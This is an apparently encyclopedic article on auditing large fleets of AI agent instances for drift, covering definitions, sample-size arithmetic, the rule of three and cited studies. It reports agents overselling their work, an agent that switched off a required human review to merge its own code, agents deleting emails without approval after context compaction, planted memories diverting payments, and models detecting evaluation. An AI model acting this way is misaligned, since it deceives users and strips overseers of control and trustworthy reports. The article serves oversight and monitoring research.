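# Detecting rare drifted instances in large AI fleets by sampling-based auditing

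## Fleets of AI instances and what an audit of them tries to find

Sampling-based auditing of an AI fleet means inspecting a random sample of an AI model's running copies to learn whether some copies in the fleet have come to behave differently from the rest. The methods come mostly from older fields with the same problem, such as surveying livestock for a rare infection and inspecting manufactured goods. They became relevant to AI once companies began running one model as thousands of separate agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools), each with its own memory.

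Planning for a fleet of 100,000 AI instances is no longer far-fetched. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for tracking them, since its launch in May. The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that an average Fortune 500 company will use over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Neither figure is a count of copies of one model, and Gartner's forecast of a ten-thousandfold rise in three years deserves some caution.

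### How one model becomes many instances

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The operator loads the file onto as many machines as demand requires, and every machine computes the same function, which takes in text and gives probabilities for the next piece of text. The input text differs from one use to another. It includes the user's latest message, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the results of any tools the model has used and, in many newer systems, notes that the software saved on earlier occasions.

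The saved notes matter most here. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts a stateless model, which takes one input and gives one output, with an agent that keeps its state from session to session. A stateless model starts every conversation from the same point. When an agent with memory finishes a task, the software stores something about it, and a later task that looks similar brings the stored note back into the input. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on tracing faulty memories, calls persistent memory a standard component of commercial agents and describes how a single wrong entry can return repeatedly and divert otherwise harmless tasks. The agent in *Springdrift* (2026) ran for 23 days and carried its context across sessions and channels. After three weeks of this, an agent's input contains a good deal that no other copy's input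 does.

Instances also differ in their instructions. *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*, the email-security company Abnormal's account of its own platform, describes teams that build their agents from a shared catalogue of tools and context, then add a system prompt for their own task. The agents all share the same underlying models.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model together with its own memory, instructions and history. It is distinct from the machine it runs on, since a machine may serve hundreds of instances and an instance may move to another machine with its memory intact. A *fleet* is all the instances of the same model for which one operator is responsible. An *interaction* is one conversation or task that an instance carries out, and is the smallest unit an auditor reads.

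Other writers define an instance differently. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties it to one user and one context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once), which makes it roughly a chat session, and notes that this basic definition leaves out memory. *The Pando Problem*, a forum essay on AI individuality, considers both a single conversation and all the conversations that run on the same weights. Both units are awkward for an audit of drift. A single conversation ends before an auditor could tell whether a change in behaviour lasts, and treating all the conversations as one unit allows only one verdict when the auditor needs many. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper that locates character more in the model than in the instance, acknowledges as a difficulty for its view that simultaneous instances of one persona can hold contradictory beliefs.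 An auditor looks for this kind of disagreement between copies.

### Why a test before release does not certify each instance

Before release, developers run a model on a set of test inputs and examine its outputs. The results are evidence about how the weights behave with those inputs. Six months later, an instance may be working from inputs that include six months of stored notes, which testers could not have tried because the notes did not exist yet.

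*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes running a system many times on the same task while holding the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory fixed. This is a sensible way to measure random variation in the outputs, but however many runs there are, they don't cover an instance whose memory has since changed.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from practice in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST, the US standards agency. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, they describe pre-release evaluation as valuable but inherently limited, because controlled environments leave out the variety of real use. The obstacles they list to monitoring after release include the difficulty of detecting drift and logs scattered across many systems. Figures for how much pre-release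 tests miss are harder to find. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that tests of the usual length, under 50 conversational turns, captured only 25% of the drift cases that eventually appeared. That paper used simulated workflows, so its figure suggests that pre-release tests miss some drift but is a poor guide to how much they would miss in any commercial fleet.

Aviation makes a similar distinction, and Chan and colleagues borrow from it. An aircraft's tail number links it to its own record of incidents and maintenance, which documents about the aircraft type can't provide. A release test resembles the approval of an aircraft type, while an audit of instances is closer to an inspection of individual planes.

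A *drifted instance* is one whose behaviour has departed lastingly from the approved behaviour because of its own history after deployment. This definition excludes occasional bad answers, which any instance may give. It also excludes faults that the operator sent to the whole fleet in an update, since inspecting almost any instance would reveal them. The *prevalence* is the share of instances in the fleet that have drifted.

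A drifted instance may look normal most of the time. Suppose an instance working as an office assistant has started approving one supplier's invoices without checking them. Its work is indistinguishable from that of normal instances on every task that doesn't involve those invoices. The *expression rate* is the share of a drifted instance's interactions in which an inspector could see the drift.

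### How auditors look, and why they sample

An auditor can read the records of what an instance did for its users, or can send it a *probe*, which is the auditor's own test prompt or task. People can do the reading, but much of it is done by *monitors*, which are automated checks, often language models themselves, that flag some of the interactions they read. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, describes monitors that track an agent's behaviour while it works, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or pass the case to a person. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

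An operator may also run a *pooled check*, a test on one figure for the whole fleet, such as the percentage of all interactions that end in failure. A pooled check does not distinguish between instances. It takes little effort, and most operators already have the necessary figures.

Auditors inspect only part of a fleet mainly because of cost. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents sign up new clients, and argue that storing and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical. They point out that network security met the same problem by sampling, for example by logging one data packet in every thousand. Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations at first added 23% to the computing cost of running a model. A redesign brought that down to about 1% by giving all traffic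 a light check and saving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. A light check of everything can therefore be affordable, but careful inspection remains scarce, and somebody has to decide which instances and interactions receive it.

### An example fleet

An imaginary fleet makes these quantities concrete, and the later calculations use the same one.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
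| Instances in the fleet | 100,000 |
| Interactions per instance per month | 1,000 |
| Interactions in the whole fleet per month | 100 million |
| Drifted instances | 100 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% |
| Expression rate | 2% |
| Interactions per month in which drift shows | 2,000 |
| Rate of the same behaviour in healthy instances | 0.1% of interactions |

The traffic is heavy but not unrealistic, at about 33 interactions a day for each instance and 3.3 million a day for the fleet. The fleet's total is about forty times the daily volume that Abnormal reports for its email investigations. The prevalence and the expression rate are assumptions, chosen to make the search hard but possible.

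In this fleet, only one instance in a thousand has drifted, and each drifted instance shows it in only one interaction in fifty. An interaction picked at random from the month's traffic therefore has a one in 50,000 chance of showing drift. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a sampling rate from network security of one record in a thousand. At that rate, an auditor would have 100,000 interactions to read, and about two of them would show drift.

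Healthy instances also produce the behaviour in question, in 0.1% of their interactions (last row of the table), because a model's outputs vary and some requests prompt it. Over a month, a healthy instance shows the behaviour about once and a drifted instance about twenty times, so a single sighting is weak evidence of drift. The first calculations treat every sighting as proof of drift, which keeps the arithmetic simple but makes the audit look more effective than it is.

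### Three things an audit might be for

"Finding drift" can mean learning whether any instance has drifted, identifying the ones that have, or estimating how many there are. These three aims require very different amounts of work. If an auditor inspected 3,000 randomly chosen instances of the example fleet, using an ideal inspection that is always right, they would find three of the hundred drifted instances on average.

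Three drifted instances are more than enough to show that drift has occurred, since one confirmed case is sufficient. The operator can then open an investigation or postpone giving the agents wider powers. If a sample contains no drifted instances, the auditor can conclude only that drift above a certain level is unlikely. Ruling out drift entirely would require inspecting the whole fleet.

Naming the drifted instances is far more demanding. An operator who wants to reset or shut them down needs to identify all hundred, and the audit has identified three. The other 97 are among the 97,000 instances that nobody inspected, and the sample doesn't directly indicate which ones. With random sampling, the expected number identified grows only in proportion to the sample size, so to name half the drifted instances, the auditor must expect to inspect half the fleet.

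Estimating the number of drifted instances falls somewhere between the two. Three cases in a sample of 3,000 suggest a prevalence of 0.1%, or about 100 drifted instances, which is the true number here. Another random sample of the same size might well have contained one case or six, and the auditor would have estimated 33 or 200. That precision may be good enough for an operator choosing between repairing instances one by one and wiping the entire fleet's memory, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that drift had doubled since the spring.

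### The argument for a modest random audit

A sample can miss every drifted instance in a fleet, so an auditor who wants to know whether drift exists has to choose a *design prevalence* in advance. This is the smallest prevalence the audit should be able to detect. The *detection probability* is the chance that the audit finds at least one drifted instance when the true prevalence equals the design prevalence. For example, an auditor might choose a design prevalence of 0.1% and a detection probability of 95%.

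With these terms it is possible to state the argument that makes sampling so attractive to anyone responsible for a large fleet:

1. The drifted share of the fleet is not below the design prevalence.
2. The auditor can draw every instance in the fleet.
3. The check recognises drift.
4. Instances behave under audit as they do otherwise.
5. The finding comes soon enough to act on.
6. Therefore, a random audit of modest size reveals drift, whatever the size of the fleet.

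The end of the conclusion relies on the fact, familiar from opinion polls, that the reliability of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, provided that the population is much larger than the sample. "Modest" therefore refers to an absolute number of instances, and a fleet ten times as large would not need an audit ten times as large. "Reveals" means only that the audit has a high probability of detecting that drifted instances exist. Even if all five premises hold, the argument does not guarantee that the audit will identify the drifted instances or give a good estimate of their number.

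The first premise compares a fact about the fleet, unknown to the auditor, with a threshold that the auditor chooses. The second concerns the *sampling frame*, the list of instances from which the auditor draws; one participant in the NIST workshops complained of not knowing who was using which systems where, including on personal devices. The third covers both the monitor and any person who reviews what it flags. The fourth would not need stating for cattle or machine parts, but Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were under evaluation. The fifth concerns time, because an instance keeps acting while the auditor is still reading, and a correct finding is of limited use if the damage is already complete.

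## What counts as a drifted instance, and how often drift shows

Whether a fleet's drifted share reaches the design prevalence depends on what the auditor counts as drift. Most of the example fleet's 100,000 instances would count as drifted within a month under a loose definition, and perhaps none would under a very strict one. The later calculations require the prevalence and the expression rate, and published research offers only partial evidence about either.

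### An exact definition

Copies of a model can behave differently because they have separate memories. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on populations of small language models, also lists chance, since a model picks each next piece of text partly at random, and differences in the work that copies receive. Only differences in history, such as separate memories, can amount to drift, so a definition has to separate them from the effects of chance and workload.

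One way to do this is to compare an instance with a fresh copy doing the same work. Suppose that instance *i* misbehaves, by the operator's standard, in a share *pᵢ* of the interactions it actually receives. Suppose also that a fresh instance, with the same weights and approved instructions but an empty memory, would misbehave in a share *qᵢ* of those interactions. The instance has drifted if

*pᵢ* − *qᵢ* > *δ*

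and if the gap is still there when a new conversation begins. The tolerance *δ* is a small margin that the operator chooses. In the example fleet a drifted instance has *p* = 2% and *q* = 0.1%, so any tolerance below 1.9 percentage points would count it.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) froze an agent's memory at different ages, gave each frozen version the same test requests, and reran every request with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the run without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had stored. Agents with memory broke the rules more often than agents without it, and the gap tended to widen as ordinary, harmless material accumulated in memory.

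The same paper shows why the fresh copy has to do the same work. The team ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. The messages dated from January 2000 to August 2001, when the company was heading for collapse. Violations increased for the agent with memory, but they also increased for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. An auditor who compared the first agent only with its own earlier record would have wrongly attributed the effect of the changing emails to its memory.

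### Hard cases

An instance that has adapted to its user will differ from a fresh copy, often in ways the user values. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen copies of one agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with identical starting conditions, separate memory files and no set task. Twelve copies recorded a jumping technique that gave access to high ground. The thirteenth never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground. A check for unusual instances would flag that copy, though it had done nothing wrong. The definition does not count it as drifted, because *p* and *q* cover only behaviour that the operator disapproves of, however common or rare.

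Drift has to be judged by the operator's standard, because users can be satisfied with an instance that has drifted. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, so it offers refunds nobody has asked for. The customers may be delighted, but if the operator never approved the practice, the instance has drifted and an audit should count it.

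A healthy instance that produces one bad output should not count as drifted. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agent on the same task and found that they usually diverged almost immediately. For Qwen3-32B, the median point of divergence was the ninth token (a word or piece of a word). Setting the model's randomness control to zero moved the median only to the 32nd token. Once runs diverge, each builds on different text, so one may end badly even if the instance has not drifted.

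A drifted instance has a higher lapse rate than a healthy one, but healthy instances lapse too. In the example fleet, a healthy instance has 1,000 interactions a month and a lapse rate of 0.1%, so its chance of at least one lapse in a month is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An auditor who counted every instance with a lapse as drifted would list about 63,000 healthy instances alongside the hundred that have drifted.

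Lapses that end with the conversation are harder to classify. One known cause is *compaction*. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out a rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. The agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, worked through a long series of harmless steps, and then got a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule.

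No model broke the rule with the whole conversation in view, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 and zero for GLM-5.1. The main experiment had 1,323 episodes, including runs with attacks and defences. For five of the models, Chen also checked whether each summary still contained the rule, including in runs with attacks. Agents broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary had dropped it, and never when the summary had kept it. Compaction raised violations of rules particular to one organization by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, which models tend to respect without a reminder, by only 6 points.

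*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for an agent that was supposed to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. The agent never deleted emails without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but did so in 30 of 100 afterwards. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced this to 13.

An audit should not count an instance as drifted if it lost its rules when a conversation was summarised and its next conversation starts with the full rules again. Otherwise, from a weekly list of drifted instances, the operator would learn only which ones had recently had long conversations. The fault is in the summarising software, which the instances share, and should be repaired there. Chen eliminated the violations in the main experiment by keeping the rules out of the summary and reinserting them word for word after each compaction.

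Some instances never start afresh. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes OpenClaw agents that keep a single session going through all their scheduled runs. A lost rule can then stay lost, and repeated compaction removes more rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction and about two in three after the tenth. In a follow-up test by Chen, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds. An audit should count such an instance as drifted, because the departure is lasting and arose from the instance's own history.

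A change shared by the whole fleet falls outside the definition, since a fresh instance shows it too and the gap between *p* and *q* is zero. Such changes can be large. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulation of agent societies, an agent in the role of "risk researcher" had a violation rate of 0.07% when it ran on Claude Sonnet and 3.6% when it ran on Grok. If an operator replaced one model with another, every instance would change at once, and counting that as drift would set the prevalence at 100% and hide the few instances that had gone wrong individually. Repeating the release tests on a fresh instance would find such a change with less work than auditing a sample of the fleet.

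Faulty hardware or serving software can also cause misbehaviour that looks like drift. Serving software degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025. To check for a hardware fault, the auditor can move the suspect instance, with its memory, to another machine. If the misbehaviour stops, the instance is healthy and the operator should examine whatever else ran on the old machine. If it continues, the faulty machine's outputs may have entered the instance's memory. In that case the instance has drifted, even though the original cause was faulty hardware.

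The same reasoning applies to sabotage. *DriftGuard* is mainly about memories that an attacker has planted. In its example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five stored notes, one of which directs payments to the attacker. The auditor should count this instance as drifted, regardless of who wrote the note, because it will keep misdirecting payments whenever it retrieves that note.

### How often a drifted instance shows it

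The expression rate is the share of an instance's interactions that give the drift an occasion to show, multiplied by the chance that it shows on such an occasion. The office assistant in the earlier example approves one supplier's invoices without checking them. If it does this every time, its expression rate of 2% means that 20 of its 1,000 monthly interactions involve that supplier.

Experiments on memory mostly measure how often drift shows when there is an occasion for it, because the researchers supply the occasion. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied whether notes about a user's private life affect an agent's professional work. In one scenario, the memory records that the user skims novels. When the agent then has to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses "quick" validation where "comprehensive" would be appropriate.

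The team wrote 105 such scenarios, covering five personal tendencies, such as impatience and thrift, and seven professional fields. Each model faced every scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that reflected the tendency. Both sets of memories were equally long and detailed, so the mere presence of notes could not explain a difference between them. The researchers then counted how many of the settings that mattered were worse than the ones the model chose without memories.

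Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of those settings got worse with neutral memories, compared with 38% to 83% with biased memories. The increase due to the bias ranged from 33 to 78 percentage points across eight models.

These figures are far too high to use as expression rates. The team generated the scenarios in a loop that revised them to produce as much drift as possible, and presents the result as a worst-case test. Part of the effect came from words that the memories and the tool settings happened to share. When the researchers moved each set of memories to a different scenario and removed the shared vocabulary, Gemini-3.1-Pro kept 85% of its excess but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. The figures also measure the share of settings, while an auditor needs the share of interactions.

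A rough conversion is still possible. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as having settings open to this kind of influence. They then tried to induce drift in a sample, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. If an instance made one tool call per interaction and used all such tools equally often, one interaction in ten would involve a flagged tool. If a fifth of those tools suited the instance's particular bias, and the drift showed in 38% to 83% of such cases, the expression rate would be about 1% or 2%. Several of these inputs are guesses, and the worst-case scenarios push the result upwards. Still, the calculation suggests that the example fleet's 2% is not absurdly low for an instance with badly biased memory.

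Other kinds of drift could be much harder to see. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work through three rounds of a standard set of programming problems while storing a digest of its strategies. When asked to write harmful code, the agent refused 99.4% of requests before it had any stored strategies and 54.4% afterwards. In ordinary use, this serious change would show only when somebody made a harmful request. If one interaction in 1,000 contained such a request, the 45-point fall in refusals would be visible in about one interaction in 2,200. An instance with 1,000 interactions a month would therefore show the drift roughly once every two months.

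In a separate test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models invented records of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of 40 cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. The team wrote the cases to test for this behavior, so this rate too applies only when such a situation arises. Al-Tawaha and colleagues based their figures partly on requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, and they explicitly warn readers not to treat the figures as prevalence in deployment.

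The gap between the two quantities also affects the choice of method. An auditor who reads records has to wait for occasions when drift would show in the instance's work, whereas an auditor who sends probes can create those occasions if they have guessed what kind of drift to look for.

### Rates from real use

Evidence from real use comes mostly from programming, where many developers publish their work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of coding-agent sessions, which now holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. Developers joined by installing a logging tool that saved each session's prompts, replies and tool calls alongside the resulting code. The contributors are early adopters willing to share their sessions publicly, so the rates may be different in private settings such as banks.

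Transluce, an AI research organization, used this collection and its own staff's sessions, 8,600 in all, to measure two behaviours. Overselling means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than it is. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's own work without permission. A language model judged each transcript against a detailed rubric, and a second model argued against every verdict of "severe", which meant that the consequences were serious or the conduct was blatant. In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule that required a human review, merged its own code and switched the rule back on.

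Baumann and colleagues report that Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Many sessions contain no review that an agent could evade, so the evasion rate must be higher among sessions with a review. The judges had trouble with omissions, such as a required review that the agent never started, because spotting one means checking the entire transcript.

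The rate of drift depends heavily on what counts as drift. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions, including an earlier release of SWE-chat, and counted any breakdown to which the developer visibly objected. By that standard, between a third and a half of sessions contained misalignment. In nine in ten of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost nothing beyond effort and trust, and only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Coding agents therefore misbehave in about 40% of sessions, 2%, or fewer than 0.1%, depending on what the operator is worried about. An auditor has to decide which misbehaviour to count before choosing a design prevalence.

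### Why a rate per session is not a prevalence

It is tempting to read the 2% as the share of coding agents that have gone wrong. But the session rate *r* mixes three unknown quantities. If *π* is the prevalence, and all drifted instances misbehave at rate *p* and all healthy ones at rate *q*, then

*r* = *π* × *p* + (1 − *π*) × *q*.

Very different fleets can satisfy this equation with *r* = 2%:

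| Fleet | Share of sessions with misbehaviour | Chance that a second session from the same instance is also bad, if the first was |
|---|---|---|
| Every instance misbehaves in 2% of its sessions | 2% | 2% |
| 10% of instances misbehave in 20% of their sessions, the rest never | 2% | 20% |
| 2% of instances misbehave in every session, the rest never | 2% | 100% |

If every instance misbehaves occasionally and a fresh copy would do the same, no instance has drifted, so the prevalence is zero and the operator needs a better model or better instructions. If 2% of instances misbehave constantly because of what they have stored, the prevalence is 2% and the operator needs to find and reset them. An auditor could distinguish these fleets by sampling two sessions from each instance, as the table's last column shows, but not by sampling only one, however large the sample.

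Tang and colleagues come close to such a test, because they recorded which sessions came from the same repository. The next session in a repository had misalignment 51.9% of the time if the previous one did, and 33.6% of the time if it didn't. If all repositories were alike and their sessions independent, both numbers would be about 41%. If stable differences between repositories accounted for the entire gap, the repositories' misalignment rates would have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points around that average.

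This is evidence that problems cluster, but only weak evidence of drift. Sessions in one repository share the agent's stored notes, but also a developer, a codebase and often an unfinished task, and any of these could carry a problem from one day to the next. The figures also cover every misalignment that a developer complained about, so severe cases alone might cluster more or less.

Session rates are also biased toward busy instances, which contribute more sessions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) drew test material from 716 filtered SWE-chat sessions, and a random hundred would have included about 31 from a single repository. The researchers instead took one session from each repository in turn, up to four per repository, so their hundred sessions covered 41 repositories. In the Transluce results, one user also accounted for almost half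 of the severe monitor evasion. That user's sessions contained unusually explicit review rules, which gave the agents more to evade. To estimate a share of instances, an audit has to sample instances first and then interactions from each.

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows many deployed instances with separate memories and reports how their rates of misbehaviour differ. The closest is the experiment by Cloos and colleagues with thirteen island agents, which recorded activities and skills rather than breaches of rules. It showed that copies with the same weights and starting point can develop clearly different habits within thirty hours, but not whether one instance in ten or one in 10,000 develops a harmful one. Operators that monitor their own agents, as OpenAI does with those it uses internally, are better placed than outsiders to find out. Without a measured prevalence,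 an auditor has to base the design prevalence on how many drifted instances the operator could tolerate.

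## How many instances to inspect, and how many interactions from each

An operator who could tolerate just under a hundred drifted instances in the example fleet would choose a design prevalence of 0.1%. A short calculation then gives the size of the audit. The simplest version assumes that inspection is always right. A more realistic version builds on it by assuming that the auditor reads a limited number of interactions from each instance.

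### The chance of at least one find

Let *π* be the prevalence, as before. An instance picked at random is healthy with probability 1 − *π*. If the fleet is much larger than the sample, the picks are practically independent, so all *n* of them are healthy with probability (1 − *π*)ⁿ. The detection probability is therefore

1 − (1 − *π*)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of instances have drifted, inspecting 300 gives the auditor a 26% chance of finding at least one. Inspecting 1,000 raises the chance to 63%, 2,995 to 95%, and 4,603 to 99%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the last two sample sizes for a different purpose, to determine how many test prompts a model must pass before testers are unlikely to have missed a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts.

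For a detection probability of 95% there is a convenient shortcut:

*n* = 3/*π*.

The 3 in 3/*π* is the number of drifted instances the auditor will find, on average, in a sample of that size. When the average is three, the chance of finding none is e⁻³, or just under 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A 90% chance requires an average of 2.3, and a 99% chance requires 4.6.

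Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. Drug regulators use it in reverse. If none of *n* patients in a trial had a certain side effect, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers first discussed the rule in 1975, though its origin seems to be unknown.

### When the size of the fleet matters

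The formula is exact only for an endless fleet. In a real one the auditor does not inspect the same instance twice, so each healthy instance crossed off the list slightly raises the share of drifted ones among the rest. If *d* of the *N* instances have drifted, a sample of *n* misses them all with probability

(*N* − *d*)/*N* × (*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … (*n* factors in all).

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Each drifted instance has an *n*/*N* chance of being sampled, and the audit fails only if it misses all *d* of them, which has a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives about 2,950 instances for the example fleet, 45 fewer than the formula for an infinite fleet.

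The table shows how many instances an auditor must inspect for a detection probability of 95%, in fleets of three sizes.

| Instances in the fleet | If 0.1% have drifted | If ten have drifted | If one has drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,590 | 2,590 | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 2,950 | 25,900 | 95,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,990 | 258,900 | 950,000 |

At a fixed prevalence, a fleet a hundred times larger needs only 400 more inspections. Sample size also depends little on population size in animal surveys. In *Surveillance System Assessment using epiR*, a guide to statistical software for disease surveys, Stevenson and Sergeant calculate that testing dairy herds for brucellosis at a design prevalence of 5% requires 66 herds if the total number is large and unknown, and 63 if there are 500.

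If the number of drifted instances is fixed, the required sample grows almost in proportion to the fleet. When only one instance has drifted, the chance of catching it equals the share of the fleet that the auditor inspects, so a 95% chance requires inspecting 95% of the fleet. The audit of 2,950 instances would catch it about 3% of the time.

A modest audit therefore works for a fleet of any size only if the operator can tolerate a fixed share of drifted instances rather than a fixed number. If drifted instances grant a few unearned refunds each, a company with ten times the business can probably absorb ten times as many such instances. If one instance could wipe a production database, the tolerable number is zero in a fleet of any size, so random sampling is the wrong tool.

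Vets can base a design prevalence on how contagious the disease is. Kopacka's *FFD*, the manual for a survey-planning program from the Austrian food safety agency, describes it as the lowest prevalence to expect if the disease is present at all, and sets it higher for more contagious diseases. A highly contagious virus is unlikely to stay in one herd out of 15,000 for long. Drift that comes from an instance's own memory has no such minimum prevalence, so one drifted instance in 100,000 is possible. Stevenson and Sergeant treat the design prevalence as a chosen value. This suits AI fleets better, but it doesn't support the first premise of the argument for a modest audit, that the drifted share is at least the design prevalence.

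### What a clean audit licenses

If the auditor inspects 2,950 instances and all are healthy, the operator may conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 instances in the fleet have drifted. "With 95% confidence" means that if 100 or more had drifted, an audit of this size would have found a drifted instance at least 95% of the time. The fleet may still contain some drifted instances. A fleet with 50 would pass the same audit 22% of the time, and a fleet with ten would pass 74% of the time.

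A clean result should be reported as an upper limit, not as a rate of zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, reports a false-signal rate of at most 13.9% for a control run in which none of 20 components set off a false signal. The rule of three, which is slightly too cautious for small samples, would have given 15%. Using the same calculation, Kaur finds that a model that refuses all 520 prompts in a standard harmful set could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts, or one in 174.

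The 95% is different from the probability that the fleet is all right, which also depends on what the operator believed before the audit. Suppose the fleet has either 100 drifted instances or none, and the operator thinks these equally likely. A clean audit then reduces the probability of drift from 50% to just under 5%. An operator who had good reason to put it at 90% before the audit should still put it at 31% afterwards.

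A clean audit also does little to distinguish a small problem from a slightly larger one. If a fleet has either 50 or 100 drifted instances, equally likely before the audit, a clean result still leaves an 18% chance that there are 100. In a more extreme case from Kaur, passing 520 prompts multiplies the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77. A test of that size therefore cannot support a laboratory's claim to have halved a rare harm.

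### Reading a few interactions from each instance

Inspecting an instance means reading its interactions, and a drifted instance in the example fleet shows its drift in only one interaction in fifty. For now, we assume that healthy instances never show the behaviour and that the monitor always recognises it, although monitor mistakes change the numbers considerably.

Let *p* be the expression rate, 2% here. If the auditor reads *m* interactions from a drifted instance, the chance of seeing the drift at least once is

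1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

The same formula applies to the interactions within an instance. Reading 35 interactions gives an even chance of recognising a drifted instance, reading 50 gives a 64% chance, and reading 150 gives a 95% chance.

An instance picked at random now produces a find only if it has drifted and the auditor recognises it. To expect three finds, the auditor needs about

*n* = 3 / (*π* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ])

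instances. With *m* = 50 that is about 4,700 instances and 235,000 interactions. With *m* = 150 it is about 3,150 instances, close to the number for an ideal inspection, but 470,000 interactions. (These figures ignore the finite size of the fleet, which would lower them by one or two percent.)

The auditor needs to read the fewest interactions when they are spread across as many instances as possible. An interaction chosen at random from the fleet has a 1 in 50,000 chance of showing drift, so 150,000 interactions will include an average of three that show it. The example fleet has 100,000 instances, so the auditor would have to read one interaction from every instance and a second from about half of them.

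Concentrating on fewer instances requires more reading in total because the sightings cluster. In the audit with *m* = 150, the auditor can expect about nine sightings from only three instances. The second and third sightings in the same instance are useful confirmation, but they don't raise the chance of finding at least one.

The minimum of 150,000 reads is 3 divided by the product of the prevalence and the expression rate, so halving either one doubles the reads needed. Under the earlier assumptions, the coding agent that lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests would show this in about one interaction in 2,200. If one instance in a thousand had drifted this way, the auditor would need at least 6.6 million reads, or almost 7% of the fleet's monthly traffic.

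A clean result is also weaker evidence when the auditor reads fewer interactions from each instance. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who meet a report of zero side effects to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. An auditor who reports a clean result from 2,950 instances should expect similar questions. If they read ten interactions from each, they had only an 18% chance of recognising any given drifted instance they inspected, which raises the upper limit on drifted instances from 100 to about 550.

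### The cheapest number of reads

Spreading the reads over the whole fleet takes the least work only if moving from one instance to the next takes no work. In practice, the auditor may have to get permission from whoever uses the instance, retrieve its records from another system and learn enough about its work to judge what is normal. Suppose opening an instance takes as much work as reading 100 interactions. Inspecting *n* instances and reading *m* interactions from each then takes as much work as *n* × (100 + *m*) reads.

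| Interactions read per instance | Chance of recognising a drifted instance | Instances opened | Interactions read | Total cost, in reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2–4% | 100,000 | 150,000 | 10.1 million |
| 10 | 18% | 16,400 | 164,000 | 1.8 million |
| 50 | 64% | 4,700 | 235,000 | 707,000 |
| 75 | 78% | 3,840 | 288,000 | 672,000 |
| 100 | 87% | 3,450 | 345,000 | 690,000 |
| 150 | 95% | 3,150 | 472,000 | 787,000 |
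| 300 | 99.8% | 3,000 | 900,000 | 1.2 million |

The best plan is now to read 75 to 80 interactions from each instance, and the thinnest spread costs fifteen times as much. At that point, one more read raises both the cost of each instance and the chance of recognising a drifted one by 0.6% of their current values. Until then, the money is better spent on further reads from the same instance, and after that on opening another. Reading anywhere from 50 to 100 interactions per instance costs at most about 5% more than the best plan.

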